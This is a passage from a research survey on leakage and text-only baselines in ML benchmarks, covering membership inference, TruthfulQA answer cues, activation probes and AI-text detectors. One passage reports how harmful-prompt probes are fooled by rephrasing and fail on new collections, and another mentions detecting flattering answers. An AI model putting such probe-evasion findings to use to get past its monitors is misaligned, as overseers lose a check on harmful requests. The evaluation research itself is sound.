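A weakness of random splits is that many held-out documents partly match something in the training data, because the web is full of repeated text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced MIMIR, a benchmark that removes held-out Pile documents with too much overlap. Meeus and colleagues found that word-count classifiers had AUCs near 0.5 on the version with milder filtering, except on computer code (0.68), and from 0.54 to 0.86 on the version with stricter filtering.

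Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* how filtering can cause this. Suppose a rare document has two copies. If both are in the training part, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both are in the held-out part, both remain, because the filter compares them only with the training part. The two parts then have different mixes of documents.

Researchers still use the faulty benchmarks. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) tested a new attack on WikiMIA and the stricter MIMIR. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) kept WikiMIA despite its known limitations, because few other benchmarks work for OpenAI's closed models.

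The results in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) show why this matters. The table sets its AUCs for the loss attack on the largest model beside Meeus and colleagues' word-count AUCs for the stricter MIMIR:

| Kind of text | Loss attack | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Medical papers | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia | 0.66 | 0.58 |
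| General web pages | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The loss attack's scores probably come from the stricter version too, since Meeus and colleagues got only 0.50 to 0.52 with this attack on the milder version of the last three kinds of text. Some of the improvement could be genuine, because the stricter filter removes more of the non-members that nearly match a training text, which are hard for any attack to reject. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from this and how much from the difference in vocabulary.

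CheckMIABench avoids the filtering problem by using models whose developers published the order of the training data and saved copies of the model during training. Wang and colleagues take one of these copies and compare texts used before it was saved with texts used after. The developers had removed duplicates and shuffled everything before training, so the two sets should have the same distribution. A word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.505, and the six attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly better than chance. Stronger attacks exist, but they require training many additional models for comparison, which Wang and colleagues couldn't afford.

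In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for members whose word frequencies closely matched those of their non-members. Word-count classifiers then had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.52, close to chance. The best attacks averaged 0.68 and did especially well on curated mathematics problems. It's hard to say how much of the 0.68 reflects memory of the training data. Because the texts were selected by their word frequencies, passing a word-count check is weaker evidence that the two sets are alike, and other differences could remain.

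An AUC near 0.5 can also hide a few very revealing words. Suppose 4% of members contain a token that no non-member contains, and all the other members look just like non-members. The AUC is

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52

A rule that searches for the token, and guesses when it isn't there, finds about 5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, which is five times as many members as guessing alone would find.

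This may explain a disagreement over LAION-MI, a benchmark of captioned images. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent benchmarks it checked, but reported that LAION-MI was mostly unaffected. Das and colleagues, however, correctly identified 8.9% of its members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. They searched for short strings of characters that occurred mainly in members. The non-members' captions were machine-translated, so some special characters, such as the non-breaking space, occurred only in members.

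### Finding the true answer without the question

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had several answer choices, one of them correct. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that two simple rules often identify the correct answer without using the question (*Gaming TruthfulQA*, 2025, posted by Turner as TurnTrout).

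One rule is to reject any answer that would also make another answer true, since only one can be correct. For example, one question was whether water can be turned into wine, and the options were that it can't, that it can, that miracles allow it and that Jesus did it. Each of the last two implies that it can, so both must be wrong. The other rule is to choose the odd one out, which here is the answer that it can't. In theory, the two rules together could get about 79.6% of 256 questions right, compared with 22.4% for guessing. A program that had a language model apply them, still without the question, got 66.6%. A word-count classifier that scores each answer separately would miss both rules, because they depend on comparing the answers.

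The benchmark's developers responded quickly with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), which introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, kept similar in format and length where possible. They also argued that models hadn't exploited the old flaw much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the full list. This is weak evidence, since random guessing also scores much higher with two options.

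The new version still contains cues to the correct answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a logistic regression on six features of an answer's text, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Dropping the negation count lowered this to 62.5%. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right response to a misconception. But a model that tends to deny claims could still score higher, even if it cannot distinguish true claims from false ones.

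A larger model can get a higher score from the answers alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B on the answer options for half of the questions, and it chose correctly on 83% of the other half. This score is harder to interpret than the six-feature classifier's 68.9%, because a language model may use factual knowledge to reject false statements. Balepur et al. (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, also found that models can sometimes infer the question from the options. The six-feature classifier can do neither, so its lower score is clearer evidence of a flaw in the answers' wording.

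Namjoo and colleagues then cleaned the benchmark by repeatedly removing the pair of answers that most reinforced the pattern and refitting the classifier each time. At the end, they put back any pairs that did no harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528.

The cleaning covers only the six features, so other cues may remain. HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, had a similar problem, and other researchers selected a cleaner subset called GoldenSwag. Models given only the answer options, without training on them, did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

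### Classifiers trained on a model's activations

Researchers also train simple classifiers, called probes, on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. If a probe can separate true answers from false ones, they may conclude that the model represents truth internally. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes with a baseline, the same kind of classifier trained on word counts instead of activations.

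Without such a comparison, a probe's score can be misleading. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes detected invented answers in HaluEval's question-answering data with an AUC of at least 0.997. But the invented answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones, and Namjoo and colleagues' six features reached an AUC of 0.973. The probes' result is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth. Their AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA are lower but more informative, because the six features reached only 0.715 on the revised version of that benchmark.

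The advantage of activation probes over word-count classifiers varies a lot between tasks. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested whether classifiers could recognise answers that flatter the user. For Gemma, tf-idf had AUCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, and the probes' AUCs were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), where the task was to distinguish ten emotions, tf-idf was right 54.6% of the time and the best probe 63.6%.

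The gap between probes and text-only baselines tends to be wider where single words are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could recognise what kind of capability a request calls for, using 220 requests with deceptive wording. The probes were right 79.1% of the time and the text-only baselines about 62%. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.97 with activations and 0.83 with tf-idf, and attributes the difference to negation and sarcasm.

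*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and the rule of always choosing the most common label. This is a sensible minimum, but a probe that passes could still be using features of the prompt that word counts miss, such as word order or style, because the model computes its activations from the prompt.

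The word-count baseline also needs enough labelled examples. Otherwise, a probe could appear to add something only because the baseline had too few. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUC of tf-idf for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined the check with tests of what their probes had learned. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy, but a naive Bayes classifier using words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, much like the genuine and fake articles in Verma's data.

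That comparison doesn't show that the probes used the same cues as naive Bayes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. That fell to at most about 17% when GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from new collections.

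Probes can generalise better than word-count classifiers. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a tf-idf classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets. Testing both classifiers on texts from other sources can therefore reveal a difference that a random split would hide.

### Detectors of AI-written text

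A baseline for AI-text detectors needs to include punctuation and layout as well as words, because people and language models may differ in those too. *SV-Detect* (2026) compares a detector based on activations with a logistic regression on simple patterns, such as the rate of dashes and curly quotation marks. The regression had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. The detector's AUCs were higher by 0.13 to 0.24 on the first and 0.09 to 0.12 on the second, so these patterns can't account for its whole score.

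*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* describes a leak that a word table can't contain. In a set of scientific abstracts from a 2024 competition, the human-written ones had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files, while the generated ones were plain blocks of text. A double space appeared in every human abstract but in only 2% of the generated ones, so checking for one classified about 99% of the abstracts correctly. Four formatting features had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.880 for a tf-idf classifier. Standard tokenizers for word counts discard spaces, so the double space never enters the vocabulary.

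On other collections in the same study, the results were reversed. Formatting was almost useless for abstracts from GPABench2 and CHEAT, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.55, but tf-idf scored at least 0.99. According to the study, tf-idf did well because the texts really do differ in style, including in average word length. A developer might prefer the word-count classifier there, because it takes less compute and the three detectors in the study mostly did worse.

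On the three sets of abstracts with the strongest formatting leaks, the best detector also did worse than a logistic regression on 27 surface features, with an F1 score of 0.868 compared with 0.951 to 0.997. Some language models' tokenizers discard extra spaces and line breaks, so detectors built on those models can't use this formatting cue even when it almost perfectly predicts the label.
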